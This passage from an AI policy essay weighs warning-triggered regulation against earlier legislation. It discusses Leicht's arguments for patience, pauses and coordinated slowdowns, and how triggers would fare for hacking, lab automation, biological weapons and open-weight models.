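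Warnings can have some effect. Eight months is a short time for Congress, the bills are much stronger than those of 2025, and the White House has obtained some of the same control informally. The next Congress may pass one of the bills. But *q* is the chance that strict rules are in force in time, and at METR's recent rates the length of tasks that models can do doubles about twice in eight months. The experience of 2026 suggests that *q* is well below 0.71 for a government that has to legislate after the warning. A government that already had the power to act would have a much better chance, because it would only need to recognise the danger and use that power.

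One of Leicht's objections, made in 2025, was that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing until some future date, so few would want to sponsor one. But in 2026 members of both parties sponsored emergency powers, and a "kill switch" proved easy to explain to voters. He may still be right about how hard it is to pass such a law.

### Holding back, and acting too late

Leicht also made a broader case for patience in *Press Play To Continue*, a March 2026 essay. He argued that the present situation is unusually favourable because several private companies lead the field and check one another, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a chip shortage keeps progress gradual enough to learn from. He thought a drastic intervention might end these conditions. He would begin with transparency and whistleblower protection, then build a well-supervised market for outside audits,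 and only then write narrow rules for the problems the audits reveal. He thinks this could take months to years.

Leicht is particularly worried that a pause would need the votes of people who care mainly about jobs, electricity prices or the power of technology companies, and that they would trade away the parts that matter most for safety, such as limits on internal development. The United States might then pause without a treaty, and the work would resume in other countries. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong reply to the essay, noted that Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium already included a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. Leicht knew of the ban but thought supply chains would move and existing chips would end up elsewhere. His worry applies much more to a general pause than to a power to stop one dangerous model. According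 to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he has since suggested that a coordinated slowdown might work even though a pause would not.

The main reply to Leicht is that triggers come too late, and some of the best support for it is in his own essays. In *A Moving Target*, he accepts that a new training method can raise capabilities almost overnight, and that people may recognise its importance only "once it's already too late". In his March 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he argued that governments would know enough to write laws for superintelligence only after human-level AI was in wide use. He expected that period to bring job losses, international tension and overwhelmed institutions. He also warned that a shock might come too late for governments to build the capacity to respond. If so, legislators would understand the problem only when they were least able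 to write a careful law.

This objection is more serious for some dangers than for others. Hacking gives many small warnings, most of them survivable, and a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be too good at it. A trigger therefore has a reasonable chance of working. Automated research inside a laboratory also gives warnings, but mostly to the company, so the trigger depends on inspectors being there. With biological weapons, the first unmistakable sign could be an outbreak. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a trigger can do almost nothing, so any rule meant to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation has to apply before anyone is certain it is dangerous.
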